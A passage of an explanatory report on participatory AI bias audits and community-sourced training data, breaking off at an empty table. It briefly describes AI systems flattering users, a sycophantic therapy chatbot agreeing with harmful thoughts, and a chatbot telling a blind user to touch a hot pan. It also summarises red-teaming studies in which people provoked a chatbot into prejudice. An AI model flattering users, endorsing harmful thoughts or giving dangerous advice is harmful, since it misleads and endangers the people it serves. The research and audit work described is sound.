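US federal policy has turned against the reasoning behind the impact ratio. Under disparate-impact law, a practice that excludes one group much more than another can be illegal even if nobody intended the disparity, unless the employer can justify the practice. An April 2025 executive order, *Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*, told federal agencies to give such cases low priority. It argued that the threat of liability pushes employers to consider race and racially balance their workforces instead of treating people as individuals.

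Defenders of disparate-impact law reply that software has no intentions, so a rule against only intentional discrimination would miss most of the harm software does. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991, and an executive order can't repeal that, so applicants can still sue, though they would usually need statistics like those in New York's audits.

A second order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (July 2025), required agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Its examples of bias included an image generator that changed the race or sex of historical figures such as the Founding Fathers. Supporters can reasonably say that officials need accurate answers, and that a developer who overcorrects for one bias creates another. Critics object that there is no agreed test for neutrality, so the order could discourage developers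 from correcting real stereotypes. One practitioner whom Reuel and colleagues interviewed had already described downplaying bias because of the political climate.

An auditor looking for stereotypes and an auditor looking for ideological bias can reach opposite verdicts on the same output. If an image model always draws chief executives as white men, the first auditor would object. If the developer fixes this by adding variety to every picture, the model may start drawing Black Founding Fathers, and the second auditor would object. A careful developer could satisfy both by adding variety only to pictures of imaginary people.

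### Which audit would catch the compliment?

None of these laws clearly requires anyone to test a supermarket chatbot for condescension. New York's law covers hiring and promotion, and Colorado's new one excludes chatbots not intended for important decisions if their terms of use forbid that use. Researchers' attention is similarly skewed. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) observes that prominent audits concentrate on consequential decisions, such as hiring and child protection. It samples everyday activities instead.

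An auditor who tested the chatbot anyway could start with error rates, checking its statements about entrances against the real buildings. The chatbot would pass if it was right equally often for wheelchair users and everyone else. It is less clear how to calculate an impact ratio, since the chatbot doesn't select anyone. The auditor could count each correct answer as a selection, but equal accuracy would then produce a ratio of 1.00.

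BBQ includes disability, but it would probably also miss a chatbot's praise of a wheelchair user for buying milk. The chatbot could still answer BBQ's questions correctly by declining to guess which of two people needs help.

A standard audit is most likely to detect bias if it uses a paired test. The auditor could write 200 questions from a wheelchair user who is going shopping alone and wants a step-free entrance, and 200 matching questions from a parent with a pushchair. Both need the same information, so there is no practical reason for the replies to differ much. If 60 replies to the wheelchair user called the shopping trip inspiring or brave, and only four replies to the parent did, chance could not plausibly explain the gap.

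A toxicity detector would probably flag none of the 400 replies, so the auditor would have to count praise. Most people would not think to do this unless they had received too many compliments themselves or had listened to someone who had. Wheelchair users would also have to say which of the 60 replies they minded, because a few might only be good-natured.

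## What happens when affected people do the auditing?

An auditor will count the supermarket chatbot's compliments only if someone has explained why they might matter. In a participatory audit, people affected by a system help choose what to test or judge the results, so a wheelchair user could herself add compliments to the list of things to test.

### From users' complaints to organised audits

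People investigated software for themselves before researchers set out to help them. Users who notice something odd sometimes compare experiences, try the system again and work out together what it is doing. According to *Participation and Division of Labor in User-Driven Algorithm Audits* (2023), some of these efforts led large technology companies to change an algorithm or stop using it, and others led lawmakers to propose new policies.

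Researchers later built tools for this kind of work, including Lam and colleagues' IndieLabel, which supports audits of programs that detect toxic comments. *MonitrLLM* (2026) credits Lam and colleagues with showing in 2022 that people without technical training can lead a large investigation if software helps them form hypotheses, gather evidence and present it.

Studies of disabled people's conversations with chatbots have also shaped audits. Kim and colleagues at Microsoft drew on stereotypes that Gadiraju and colleagues had identified in the focus groups cited in *When Disability Disclosure Travels* for their list of disability harms. The Microsoft team gives the example of a chatbot telling a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg was done. In the team's tests, about 14% of ordinary questions, not meant to provoke the chatbot, drew a harmful reply.

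### Who decides at each step

Suppose a disability organisation wants to audit the supermarket's chatbot with 20 wheelchair users. It has to recruit them, agree on the harms to look for, train them, let them test the chatbot, interpret what they found and report it to someone who can change the chatbot. The wheelchair users could make the decisions at every step or only type questions that someone else wrote.

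Choosing which harms to test for gives participants a great deal of influence, because testers mostly find what they look for. Participants can also change the definition of a harm partway through. For the 2025 dissertation *Data-Driven and Participatory Approaches toward Neuro-Inclusive AI*, Naba Rizvi had annotators label sentences for anti-autistic language over several rounds, then meet to relabel some of them together. They simplified the labels at that meeting. The task was hard partly because some sentences look harmless on their own. In one example, only the surrounding sentences showed that the writer was alluding to the false claim that vaccines cause autism.

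Training can help people test an AI system, but it can also influence what they look for. Solyst, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Youth AI Auditing*, asked 17 teenagers to make an image generator, an image search and a search bar produce something wrong or harmful. The teenagers drew on their hobbies, their identities and their knowledge of current trends. They then had a 15-minute lesson on fairness, with examples such as an image search for "secretary" that showed mostly white women, and tried again. Their ideas about what to test were more developed the second time. The lesson may have helped, but they had also had practice, and the examples had just shown them what an adult considered biased.

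Researchers often take over once the testing is done. They group the testers' comments into themes and write the report, so they decide which complaints belong together and which come first. Testers can't normally change a commercial chatbot, so any fix depends on its developer.

### Four systems on paper

Pranav, Valentine and colleagues (2026), in *Queering the Audits*, describe a 90-minute audit that the community organisation Queer in AI held at a 2025 AI conference. The 16 participants were queer people with backgrounds in AI, but none had formal training in auditing. They worked in four groups, each with a written description of a type of system:

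- a therapy chatbot for queer young people
- a free chatbot that chooses advertisements using what people tell it about their identity, relationships and mental health
- a program that removes sexually explicit images from social media
- the work of labelling hateful content to train such programs.

Each group had 30 minutes to list harms under four headings, the "4Cs", which come from research on risks to children online. Content covers what a system produces, labels or promotes. Conduct covers the behaviour it makes possible or normal. Contact covers the connections it creates or cuts off, and contract covers the terms on which people use it or work for it. The groups also considered the stage at which each harm arose, from the first definition of the problem to the final evaluation.

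The group that examined the therapy chatbot worried that transcripts of past therapy would teach it to treat being queer as an illness. They thought a chatbot built to please its users would agree with harmful thoughts that a good therapist would challenge. But they recognised that it might do more good than harm for someone who couldn't safely see an accepting therapist.

The group that looked at the advertising chatbot worried that users couldn't tell support from salesmanship. Someone who mentioned a gambling problem might see casino promotions, and the company could use a person's account of coming out to sell them things. The group that looked at image removal asked who had defined "sexually explicit" and whose idea of an acceptable body the definition reflected. They expected drag performers and transgender people to have posts removed and then start censoring themselves.

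The last group pointed out that queer people who label hateful posts spend their working day reading abuse about themselves. In countries that criminalise them, they can't explain why the work distresses them without putting themselves in danger. The group also criticised forms that allow only "harmful" or "not harmful", because a labeller who knows little about queer culture may mark a drag performance or a discussion of queer health as harmful.

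All four groups traced serious harms to how someone had defined the problem or collected the data. If they are right, an auditor who examines only a system's outputs will detect harms without finding their causes, as could easily have happened with the health algorithm that predicted cost instead of illness. However, every group used the same worksheet, which asked questions such as who had decided that the problem needed solving. Pranav and colleagues accept that this may explain some of the agreement.

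The groups predicted harms without testing a working system. The paper supports many of their points with earlier research, which makes the predictions more credible but leaves it unclear whether the groups found anything new. The workshop is better evidence that people without audit training can produce a sensible list of risks in half an hour. Community members also had unusual control over the workshop, since organisers of Queer in AI wrote the scenarios and helped write the paper.

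### Teachers who saw different things

Public schools in Hawai'i must teach Hawaiian language and culture, and many of their teachers now use AI to prepare lessons. Zhao, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Knowledge Counts?*, held four one-hour workshops with 22 educators from two elementary schools on O'ahu. The workshops were intended to design auditing tools rather than carry out an audit, but participants described problems they had encountered and reacted to real output from ChatGPT and Gemini.

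One example was a maths puzzle for pupils in Honolulu about friends picking pineapples. Most participants found it offensive, because pineapple plantations played a part in Hawai'i's colonisation, and some would have preferred a crop their pupils know, such as taro. The puzzle also had a fault that anyone could find by doing the arithmetic, because its numbers work only if one child picked 4.8 pineapples.

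Other faults took local knowledge to spot. One teacher noticed ChatGPT confusing two traditional stories about Maui. In a generated picture of a Hawaiian classroom, all the children looked Polynesian, though one teacher estimated that about 30% of the pupils at their school were white. A chatbot's account of Captain Cook's visit mentioned his death but left out his attempt to kidnap the island's ruling chief and the diseases his crew brought.

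Participants did not all recognise the same faults. Some people in one workshop saw no bias in the pineapple puzzle. The group also looked at a faulty picture of an *'ohe kāpala*, a carved bamboo stamp for decorating cloth, which participants said they had never heard of. A Native Hawaiian participant in another workshop predicted that teachers newly arrived from the mainland would use such a picture "without thinking twice".

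"Teacher in Hawai'i" is therefore too broad for choosing auditors of this material, much as "disabled" is too broad for choosing people to judge remarks about wheelchairs. Kim and colleagues similarly found at Microsoft that each rater gave the highest harm scores to categories that matched their own disability.

Zhao and colleagues suggest giving auditors different roles. A newcomer could flag a doubtful picture, and someone with more cultural knowledge could review it. Auditors who disagreed would record their reasons. This would make good use of what each person knows, but someone would have to decide who counts as knowledgeable, the difficulty Bright raised about standpoints.

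Participants also wanted a tool that shows where a claim came from, including who wrote the source and who taught that person. An ordinary citation would not be enough, because a proverb or story can have several legitimate interpretations. An outside auditor would probably have checked whether the chatbot's version was correct, and might never have thought to ask who taught the writer.

### Looking for insults about oneself

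In South Korea, *jibangdae* is a derogatory word for universities outside the Seoul area, whose graduates often face prejudice from employers and in dating. *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (Kim, Lim and colleagues, 2026) reports a study in which 20 students and graduates of these universities each spent 45 minutes trying to get a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, to express such prejudice. They made 82 attempts and judged 52 of them successful.

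Participants also marked 139 instances of harmful behaviour and 41 of safe behaviour in the replies. The most common harm, with 35 instances, was an unstated assumption that people from regional universities are inferior. In another 27, the chatbot described discrimination as a fact of life without criticising it. Participants consistently considered it harmful when replies advised people to overcome discrimination by their own efforts, though an outsider might take this advice for encouragement.

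Participants were also dissatisfied with some of the safe replies. One found it hypocritical that the chatbot could express prejudice in many ways but kept repeating the same answer when opposing it. A developer who counted only harmful replies would miss this complaint.

Participants were less sure about replies that used statistics or sounded logical. Many tried to set their feelings aside and marked such replies as safe even though they found them upsetting. The study gave them authority to judge the chatbot, but some seem to have deferred to it because it sounded well informed.

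The figures don't show how often ordinary users would see these replies, because participants were trying to provoke the replies and decided for themselves whether they had succeeded. Participants thought their experience helped them ask deeper questions than an outsider could, but the study can't show whether this is true because no outsiders took part.

### Would other auditors have found the same harms?

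Researchers often argue that experts miss problems that users soon discover. *Understanding Practices, Challenges, and Opportunities for User-Engaged Algorithm Auditing in Industry Practice* (2022) gives a plausible reason: some harms arise only when people use a system in a particular setting, or only people in that setting recognise them as harms.

But users also have the advantage of being numerous. Suppose a chatbot makes a serious mistake in one conversation out of 10,000. An expert who reads 1,000 conversations has about a 10% chance of seeing it. A million users with one conversation each will run into it about 100 times, even if none of them has special insight. So if users found a fault after a product's release, that doesn't show that a few of them would have found it in an afternoon's audit.

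There is little controlled evidence. In the DeepMind study by Weidinger and colleagues, in-group attackers did no better than outsiders, although everyone had detailed instructions about what to attack. In the study by Smith and colleagues, disabled people approved of GPT-4o's notes, which suggests that some of their knowledge is available without recruiting anyone. Pranav and colleagues say they did not compare their workshop with an ordinary audit, so they cannot show that it found harms a technical audit would miss.

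In *All Eyes on the Ranker*, Rezk, Di Campli San Vito and colleagues (2026) planted a fault in search results to measure what auditors miss. They altered a biography so that a search engine moved it from 17th place into the top five results for the painkiller Tylenol. The 21 participants were recruited through a Scottish university and weren't chosen as members of a marginalised group. They accepted the results at first, and became suspicious only after the organisers repeatedly asked them to look more closely.

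Earlier in the same workshops, participants had easily noticed that the people on a list of famous doctors were mostly dead men. They had also seen that this search engine was much better than a cruder one, and Rezk and colleagues think they became less careful because they trusted it. Wheelchair users might likewise spot a condescending remark at once but accept a wrong answer about an entrance because the chatbot had been right so far.

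A fair comparison would need more than one team of each kind, because even similar teams can find different harms. Suppose a chatbot has 40 harmful behaviors, and any competent team has a 50% chance of finding each one. Two teams of wheelchair users would each find about 20, including about ten that the other missed. So if a team of wheelchair users found ten harms that one team of professional auditors had missed, we couldn't attribute the difference to lived experience.

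Researchers could instead recruit several teams of wheelchair users and several of non-disabled people, and train half the teams of each kind in auditing. This would separate the effect of using a wheelchair from that of training. Every team would need the same version of the chatbot, the same amount of time and the same pay. The teams should also choose what to look for, since lived experience may help most with that choice.

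Judges would then assess all the reported harms without knowing who had found them. Non-disabled judges might dismiss the compliment about shopping, while wheelchair users might be more likely to consider it harmful, so the researchers should include both groups and publish their verdicts separately. The researchers should also count false alarms, because a team could find more harms by reporting everything. Planting a few faults would help show what every team had missed, though researchers can plant only faults they already know about.

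### What the testing did to the testers

Kim, Lim and colleagues gave their participants psychological questionnaires immediately before and after the 45-minute task. The effect size in the table is the average change divided by the standard deviation of the changes, so a value of 1 means the average change was as large as the typical spread in changes between people.

| Measure | Change | Effect size | p-value |
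| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Distress | Rose | 1.08 | below 0.001 |
| Negative emotions | Rose | 1.00 | below 0.001 |
| Awareness of stigma | Rose | 0.71 | 0.005 |
| Esteem for one's group | Fell | 0.47 | 0.049 |
| Personal self-esteem | No significant change | – | 0.241 |
| Positive emotions | No significant change | – | 0.708 |

The fall in esteem for the group is the least certain of the four changes. With six measures, a strict correction for multiple tests would require a p-value below about 0.008, which only the other three changes would meet. The study also had no control group, so it doesn't show how much of the distress came from being the target. People might also feel worse after 45 minutes of eliciting insults about someone else. The study didn't follow up with participants to see how long the effects lasted.

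Five of the 20 participants had reactions worrying enough for the researchers to recommend further support. These reactions included a pounding heart, shame and a feeling that the future might not turn out well. One participant felt that "the whole world is speaking" through the chatbot, since it had learned from what everyone writes. Succeeding at the task could also hurt participants, because it meant getting a convincing insult from the chatbot.

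Yet 14 of them wanted more than 45 minutes, and most were glad they had taken part. Several felt proud of their skill or thought they were protecting other people. A developer shouldn't use these benefits to excuse the distress, especially if it plans to employ people for months rather than one session.

To protect participants, the researchers warned applicants about the content and excluded seven who showed signs of trauma. Participants could stop at any time on full pay, and staff trained in counselling psychology watched for distress. Afterwards, participants had a meditation break and a debriefing. Counselling was available for a week. Because everyone received the same protection, the study doesn't show which precautions worked.

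Excluding people at risk is sensible, but it may remove those whom prejudice has hurt most. Auditors could still involve them in choosing which harms to test for, which doesn't require reading new insults.

Kim, Lim and colleagues also suggest teaching testers beforehand that a chatbot's answers don't represent what society thinks of them, and counting good replies as achievements. Some participants were relieved when the chatbot refused to insult them but disappointed that they had failed at the task. Counting these refusals as useful results would give participants less reason for disappointment and give the developer examples of replies that the group finds reassuring.

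Companies may offer much less protection. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who did red-teaming or worked closely with it. Most of the companies the interviewees described provided no formal psychological support. One woman said her managers had gradually moved the checking of AI-generated pornography from men to women after men found it distressing or left. This is one person's account of one workplace, but it illustrates the risk that people recruited for what they can recognise may end up with the most upsetting work.

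### Who gets paid, and who turns up

Users who investigate a product on their own are in effect testing it for the company, presumably without pay. Organised audits usually compensate participants. The Korean participants received $38 for a session of two to two and a half hours, or roughly $15 to $19 an hour. The educators in Hawai'i received a $40 gift card for one hour, and the teenagers received $10 an hour.

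Kim, Lim and colleagues want pay to reflect participants' emotional effort and experience as well as their time. But pay doesn't solve every problem. Teachers in Hawai'i already felt they had to double-check AI output that was supposed to save them work. Zhao and colleagues warn against leaving most of the auditing to marginalised members of a community, which could easily happen if they recognise the most faults.

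Volunteers are also unusual people. Everyone in the queer audit was attending an AI conference, and 15 of the 17 teenagers had some computing experience. Microsoft found its workshop participants through a network of disabled employees, which presumably left out people whose disabilities keep them out of work. Táíwò's warning about who gets into the room applies to all three groups.

How much it matters that volunteers are unusual depends on what the audit is for. One unusual volunteer can discover a real fault, and the developer can check it. But if eight of ten volunteers dislike a reply, that doesn't mean 80% of the group would. Unusual volunteers can also miss harms. AI researchers might never think of a problem that someone with little education would have in understanding a chatbot's terms of use. Pranav and colleagues recommend repeating their method with people who have no technical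 background, and an organiser could reach them through clinics, libraries or local groups.

### Reports that change nothing

Mona Sloane and colleagues call it "participation-washing" when an organisation uses people's involvement to make a project look fair without giving them real influence. For example, a company could invite 20 wheelchair users to test its chatbot a week before launch, release it unchanged, and still truthfully announce that wheelchair users had tested it.

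Late testing makes this more likely. Eleven of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed described red-teaming that began only after the software existed, and four described it starting just before release. By then, a serious finding means expensive changes and a delay. One tester said a manager had hinted at letting the company's defenders win. Another team found it could switch off the sensors behind a weather-prediction system, and its leaders ordered it to stop the attacks.

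These testers were mostly insiders with technical skills. Outside volunteers would probably find it even harder to make a company listen. But they don't depend on the company for a salary, so they can publish their findings unless they have signed a confidentiality agreement. Public pressure may have contributed to the changes that followed some of the earlier user-led audits.

Ren and colleagues recommend testing throughout development, while changes are still easy to make. Pranav and colleagues want affected people to help define the problem, and would require ethical review before a company builds a system for vulnerable people. Participants could then say that a therapy chatbot for queer teenagers should not exist at all, which a company is unlikely to ask them about once it has spent a year building one.

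Before the first session, an organiser can also settle who will receive the report, when they must reply and whether any finding would delay the launch. The company could then publish each finding beside the change it made or its reason for refusing. Participants wouldn't get everything they asked for, but anyone could see whether they had influenced the result.

An audit can be useful even if the developer never responds. The participants in Hawai'i mainly wanted to decide whether a lesson plan suited their own pupils, or whether to use AI for it at all, and they had the authority to make both decisions. They rarely talked about improving ChatGPT for everyone. Some hoped their pupils would learn to question AI by flagging its mistakes.

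Throwing away the pineapple puzzle doesn't help the next teacher who asks for a puzzle, so Zhao and colleagues propose a shared collection of reports. They would keep it on local computers because participants feared that outsiders might misuse Hawaiian cultural material. The workshop groups disagreed about who should run the collection. One favoured state education officials, another wanted no government involvement, and a third preferred to let each school decide.

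## Can missing experience be put into a model?

When auditors show that a chatbot condescends to wheelchair users, the developer can instruct it not to praise people for shopping, but this fixes only one fault that someone has already described. Changing the chatbot's behaviour more broadly requires training material, which can be text or pictures to learn from, people's choices between possible replies, or rules to follow. A wheelchair user could write about her trips to the supermarket, pick the plain reply over the flattering one, or propose a rule that chatbots shouldn't praise disabled people for ordinary tasks.

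### A bias test from a survey

Developers usually add text to a model through fine-tuning. They take a model already trained on a large corpus and train it further on a smaller, chosen one. The model predicts words in the new text, and training adjusts it slightly after each error, making it more likely to produce similar text.

To find out whether this reduces bias, researchers need a test that reflects what a community objects to. For *WinoQueer*, Felkner, Jang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 295 English-speaking LGBTQ+ adults, recruited through university mailing lists, community chat groups and social media. The researchers asked which stereotypes had harmed respondents personally, and counted emotional distress as harm, as well as violence or lost opportunities. They extracted 182 claims from the answers, such as that transgender people are faking their identity.

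They combined these claims with 11 template sentences, a set of names and pronouns, and nine identity groups. They then paired each sentence with one making the same claim about a straight or cisgender (not transgender) person. One pair is "LGBTQ people are sinful" and "Heterosexual people are sinful". The test has 45,540 pairs.

A program then scores each sentence by adding up log P(u) for every word u that the two sentences share, where P(u) is the probability the model gives that word in context. The sum leaves out the identity word, because a rare word such as "pansexual" would make its sentence look improbable whatever the model had learned about pansexual people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the sentence about the LGBTQ+ person scores higher, so the ideal is 50. Twenty models averaged 66.5, which means they gave the stereotype the higher score about twice as often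 as its counterpart.

### Text about a community and text by it

Felkner and colleagues took 16 of these models and fine-tuned two copies of each, one on 118,894 American news articles on LGBTQ+ issues and the other on about 4.3 million tweets. Each collection covered 2015 to 2022 and contained about 4.1 million sentences. The last column of the table, calculated from the published scores, gives the average distance above or below the ideal score of 50.

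| Extra training text | Average bias score | Average distance from 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 66.5 | 16.5 |
| News articles | 57.2 | 9.2 |
| Tweets | 49.5 | 7.5 |

The tweets lowered the average score by 17.0 points and the news by 9.3. (The paper gives 18.0 and 10.3 because its table has a subtraction error for one model.) Felkner and colleagues conclude that a community's own writing works better than journalists' writing about it.

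The tweets' advantage is smaller than the averages suggest. Half of the models trained on tweets scored below 50, meaning they attached the stereotypes more often to straight and cisgender people. The average of 49.5 looks almost perfect because scores above and below 50 cancel out. Judged by distance from 50, training on tweets did better than training on news by less than two points, and for six of the 16 models, training on news gave the closer score.

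It is also uncertain how many of the tweets came from LGBTQ+ people, because the researchers searched for anti-trans bill numbers and for hashtags linked to protests and LGBTQ+ events, which friends, politicians and companies use too. Tweets also differ from news in tone and length. The researchers did not train any copies on unrelated tweets, so they can't separate the effect of who wrote the text from the effect of learning from Twitter.

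The benefits were also uneven. Fine-tuning helped most with stereotypes about LGBTQ+ people in general and much less with those about nonbinary and asexual people, probably because fewer of the texts concerned them. The original models had shown the most bias against asexual people, so the group with the greatest need got relatively little help. Fine-tuning on text by disabled people could easily do little for wheelchair users if most of the text came from people with other disabilities.

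### Languages that few models know

Communities have also made data for languages that are under-represented on the web. Thieme, Marques and colleagues (2026) name Masakhane as an example in *Engaging Communities Meaningfully in Defining Disability Representation for AI Image Generation*. Masakhane is a network of African researchers and volunteers who build datasets and translation systems for African languages. Many of its contributors had no formal training in the field when they joined.

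In 2018, Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in the far north of New Zealand, ran a competition in which people recorded themselves reading Māori phrases. About 2,500 people recorded some 300 hours of speech in ten days. Te Hiku used the recordings, each paired with its written phrase, to train speech recognition software.

Success is easier to measure with transcription than with condescension, since a Māori speaker can compare a recording with its transcript and count the wrong words. But software can learn to transcribe Māori accurately without learning anything about what Māori speakers have been through.

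### Pictures of life with a prosthesis

Andreas Onea, a Paralympic swimmer who lost his left arm as a child, asked an AI tool to draw him as an action figure. It first refused, supposedly because of a content violation, and later drew a figure with an extra half arm. Ottobock, a prosthesis maker, tells his story in *Human reality, not cyborg clichés* (2026), which announces a free library of about 800 images of people with arm and leg prostheses. The company released the library in July 2026 on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models and data.

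Ottobock's *We're showing AI what it's been missing* describes how prosthesis users made the library with software from Microsoft. They picked the themes that AI handles worst, such as family life and work. They then chose images and wrote notes on what each one shows and why it matters. They also decided what to leave out, and judged AI-generated pictures against their themes. A developer could use the images and notes to fine-tune an image generator.

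It is unclear how many people supplied the pictures. In its corporate announcement, the company says that more than 60 participants submitted images and videos. In its American announcement (Ottobock, 2026), it says that some images came from its own collections, and it describes the 60 or so people as campaigners who wrote letters to AI.

Ottobock has not reported results from any model trained on the library, and 800 images may be too few for some uses. Microsoft's *Why better AI starts with the people it often misses* says that training and testing typically take thousands of examples. Thieme and colleagues reply in effect that small collections can still be vital for fine-tuning. Disabled people have already helped Microsoft train its own image models. Disability Scoop's *Microsoft Tweaking AI Depictions Of People With Autism, Other Conditions* (2025) reports that earlier versions drew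 people with dwarfism as fantasy characters and blind people in blindfolds.

The library may be more useful for testing at first. Thieme and colleagues cite research in which common automatic scores were low for realistic pictures of assistive devices and high for wrong ones, such as Braille displays drawn as sheets of paper. A developer who relied on those scores could make the pictures worse while believing they had improved.

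Communities also have to decide whether to show life as it is or as they want others to see it. Thieme and colleagues faced this choice while working with three organisations for people with dwarfism or impaired vision. One of them, Kilimanjaro Blind Trust Africa, wants pictures of well-dressed businesspeople and active farmers instead of beggars. That is a sensible response to a stereotype, but a model trained on such pictures would learn the image the group prefers, which may leave out its poorest members.

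### Choosing between replies

Someone with no time to write can still choose between two replies. In the usual method, a developer trains a second model, called a reward model, to predict people's choices, then adjusts the chatbot to favour replies that the reward model scores highly. Another method skips the reward model and makes the chosen replies more probable and the rejected ones less so.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024) records the preferences of 1,500 people born in 75 countries. Each participant described their background and values, then held up to six conversations with AI models on subjects they chose. Up to four models answered the opening message, and the participant rated each reply on a sliding scale. The dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 21 models.

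The choice of people changed which model ranked first. Compared with the overall ranking, Llama 7B dropped seven places among participants in Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those in Africa. Even two random samples of 100 people could produce quite different rankings, so some of these regional differences may be noise.

Kirk and colleagues also simulated what would happen if a small panel chose one model for everybody. They drew 100 Americans, found the model those people rated highest, and checked how other groups had rated it. Panels of 100 white people chose models that were slightly better for the population as a whole than those chosen by representative panels, but worse for non-white people. A developer who looked only at the average would have preferred the all-white panels. Even the most popular model was a participant's first choice at most 45% of the time when shown beside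 three random other models.

The main study shows that a developer would get a different result by asking different people. It did not train a model on these ratings, so it does not show how far training would move a model towards any of those people's views. The participants were also English-speaking online workers, and the sample leaned white, Western and educated.

### When none of the replies will do

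People can only choose from what they are shown. If all four draft replies call a wheelchair user's shopping trip inspiring, she can pick the least irritating one, but the developer won't learn from her choice that she wanted none of them.

Zhang, Milli and colleagues at Meta found this problem on a large scale in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025). They surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India, who chose between replies that expressed different values. For a message about coping with a loss, for instance, one person might want a reply that draws on their faith, and another might want a secular one. Preferences varied widely within every country, but 21 language models writing in English nearly always gave secular replies that stressed self-expression. Those replies matched only 41% of the participants' preferences.

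Asking a model for four replies separately didn't help much, because the replies tended to be much the same. Only 15% of the sets contained a reply with traditional values. When Zhang and colleagues instead asked a model to write all four replies together and make them "represent diverse values", that share rose to 60%.

The researchers tested the effect on training with two of Meta's models, Llama 3.1 8B and Llama 3.3 70B. Models fine-tuned towards a particular value on ordinary sets of replies beat the originals about half the time, as expected by chance. Those trained on the varied sets won roughly 70–90% of the time. The experiment shows that a model can learn a preference when the replies differ. But it used no human choices, because GPT-4o both picked the preferred replies for training and decided which model had won.

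Zhang and colleagues did collect human choices for Community Alignment, the dataset they released. It has 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries, two-thirds of them in languages other than English. Participants explained their choice in 44% of the comparisons, so a wheelchair user could in principle say why she rejected a compliment. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see disagreement that a single vote would hide.

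The researchers balanced part of the dataset by age, gender and ethnicity, but not by disability. If one participant in a hundred used a wheelchair, there would be about 36 wheelchair users, and few of their conversations would be about access or condescension. The varied replies wouldn't necessarily help them either. A model asked for diverse values might offer a religious compliment and a secular one, and someone has to know that a reply with no compliment is also worth including.

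### Turning a discussion into rules

Rules can cover situations unlike any example in the data. In Constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic, the developer writes a list of principles, called a constitution. A model compares pairs of draft replies and picks the one that better fits a principle, such as "choose the response that is most respectful". The developer then trains the chatbot on those choices, much as it would on choices made by people.

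In *STELA*, Bergman, Marchal and colleagues (2024) at Google DeepMind tried to find out what rules marginalised people would want. They held eight online discussions with 44 Americans, in separate groups for women and for Latino, African American and Southeast Asian people. Each group discussed invented chatbot conversations that the researchers considered borderline. In one, a software engineer from rural Southeast Asia asks about a scholarship, and the chatbot says that five years of work have made them ineligible. A participant objected that this could discourage someone from studying at all.

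The researchers turned such comments into 38 rules, and outside experts checked that the wording was faithful. Under one rule, a chatbot should not assume anything about a user's identity, preferences or intentions unless the user has stated it. That would arguably cover the shopping compliment, which assumes the trip was difficult.

About 21% of the classifications given to these rules concerned impartiality, compared with 4% for the rules of DeepMind's own Sparrow chatbot and zero for those of Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama 2. The companies' rules focused more on preventing harm. But the researchers had deliberately left out grossly toxic conversations, so participants had less reason to ask for rules against threats and abuse.

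The study also had no comparison group of other Americans, who might have wanted impartiality just as much. Some rules, such as the Latino participants' rule against the term "illegal aliens", did seem to come from a particular group's experience. Nobody trained a model on the participants' rules, and Bergman, Marchal and colleagues say it remains to be seen whether those rules would prevent more harm than developers' rules do.

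### A constitution from the public

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, trained a model on rules from the public. They asked 1,002 American adults how a chatbot should behave. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and region, but participants were not selected by race. Participants voted on one another's statements and could add their own. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

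To stop a large faction from outvoting a small one, the researchers sorted participants into two groups by how they had voted and scored each statement by multiplying the groups' rates of agreement. A statement supported by 90% of one group and 80% of the other would score 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, just below the cut-off of 0.723. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) still objects that the process amounts to a kind of majority rule.

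The formula protects a minority only if its members vote differently from others on many statements and so form their own group. Suppose all ten wheelchair users in the sample support a rule against praising disabled people for ordinary tasks, but 40% of the other participants pass because they have never thought about it. Support is then about 60% in both opinion groups, so the rule scores 0.36 and fails.

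The public's constitution did include more general principles. One was to prefer replies that were "most understanding of, adaptable, accessible, and flexible to people with disabilities", and Anthropic's constitution had nothing so specific. The public's version also put more weight on impartiality, even though its participants came from the general population. The emphasis on impartiality in STELA may therefore reflect a difference between the public and developers more than anything particular to marginalised groups.

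Huang and colleagues then trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The model trained on the public's constitution had lower bias scores in all nine categories of the BBQ stereotype test, and the improvement was comparatively large for disability. The models did equally well in mathematics and general knowledge, and people found them about equally helpful.

Because everything else stayed the same, this is good evidence that the rules changed the model's behaviour, but weaker evidence that the model understood disabled people better. BBQ rewards a model for saying it can't tell, and the public's version also declined more often to answer questions about political opinions. A constitution that stresses impartiality could lower the bias score just by making the model more cautious.

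A rule's effect also depends on how the model interprets it. A model asked which of two replies is more understanding of people with disabilities might well pick the one that calls a disabled person's shopping trip inspiring. Huang and colleagues could not directly measure whether their model followed its principles, and *C3AI* (2025) notes that nobody had yet investigated how far such models follow a particular principle.

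### What laboratories have done since

OpenAI compared public opinion with its existing Model Spec, the company's public description of how its models should behave. OpenAI's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies with about 1,000 people. Its *Collective alignment* (2025) reports that the company surveyed over 1,000 people worldwide, found that they largely agreed with the Model Spec, and made changes where they didn't. Participants therefore had some influence, but broad agreement among 1,000 people is weak evidence of the views of a group with perhaps ten members in the sample.

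Anthropic's staff wrote its current constitution with help from several Claude models. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges outside reviewers and states that it directly shapes Claude's behaviour. In May 2026 Anthropic described early conversations with religious, philosophical and cultural communities, which it hopes might inform the constitution and the choice of behaviours to test. This input is tied less directly to training than in the 2023 experiment, in which votes determined which statements were used.

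The Collective Intelligence Project, the non-profit that ran that experiment with Anthropic, has since tried to make the method available to others. Its *Community Models* describes a process any group could use to write a constitution for an open model. A disability organisation could make its own chatbot this way, but the supermarket would still have to agree to use it.

### Mostly small or old models

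None of the controlled tests used a model current in late 2026. The table shows what each project trained. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and the largest models have hundreds of billions or more.

| Project | What people supplied | Models trained and tested |
| --- | --- | --- |
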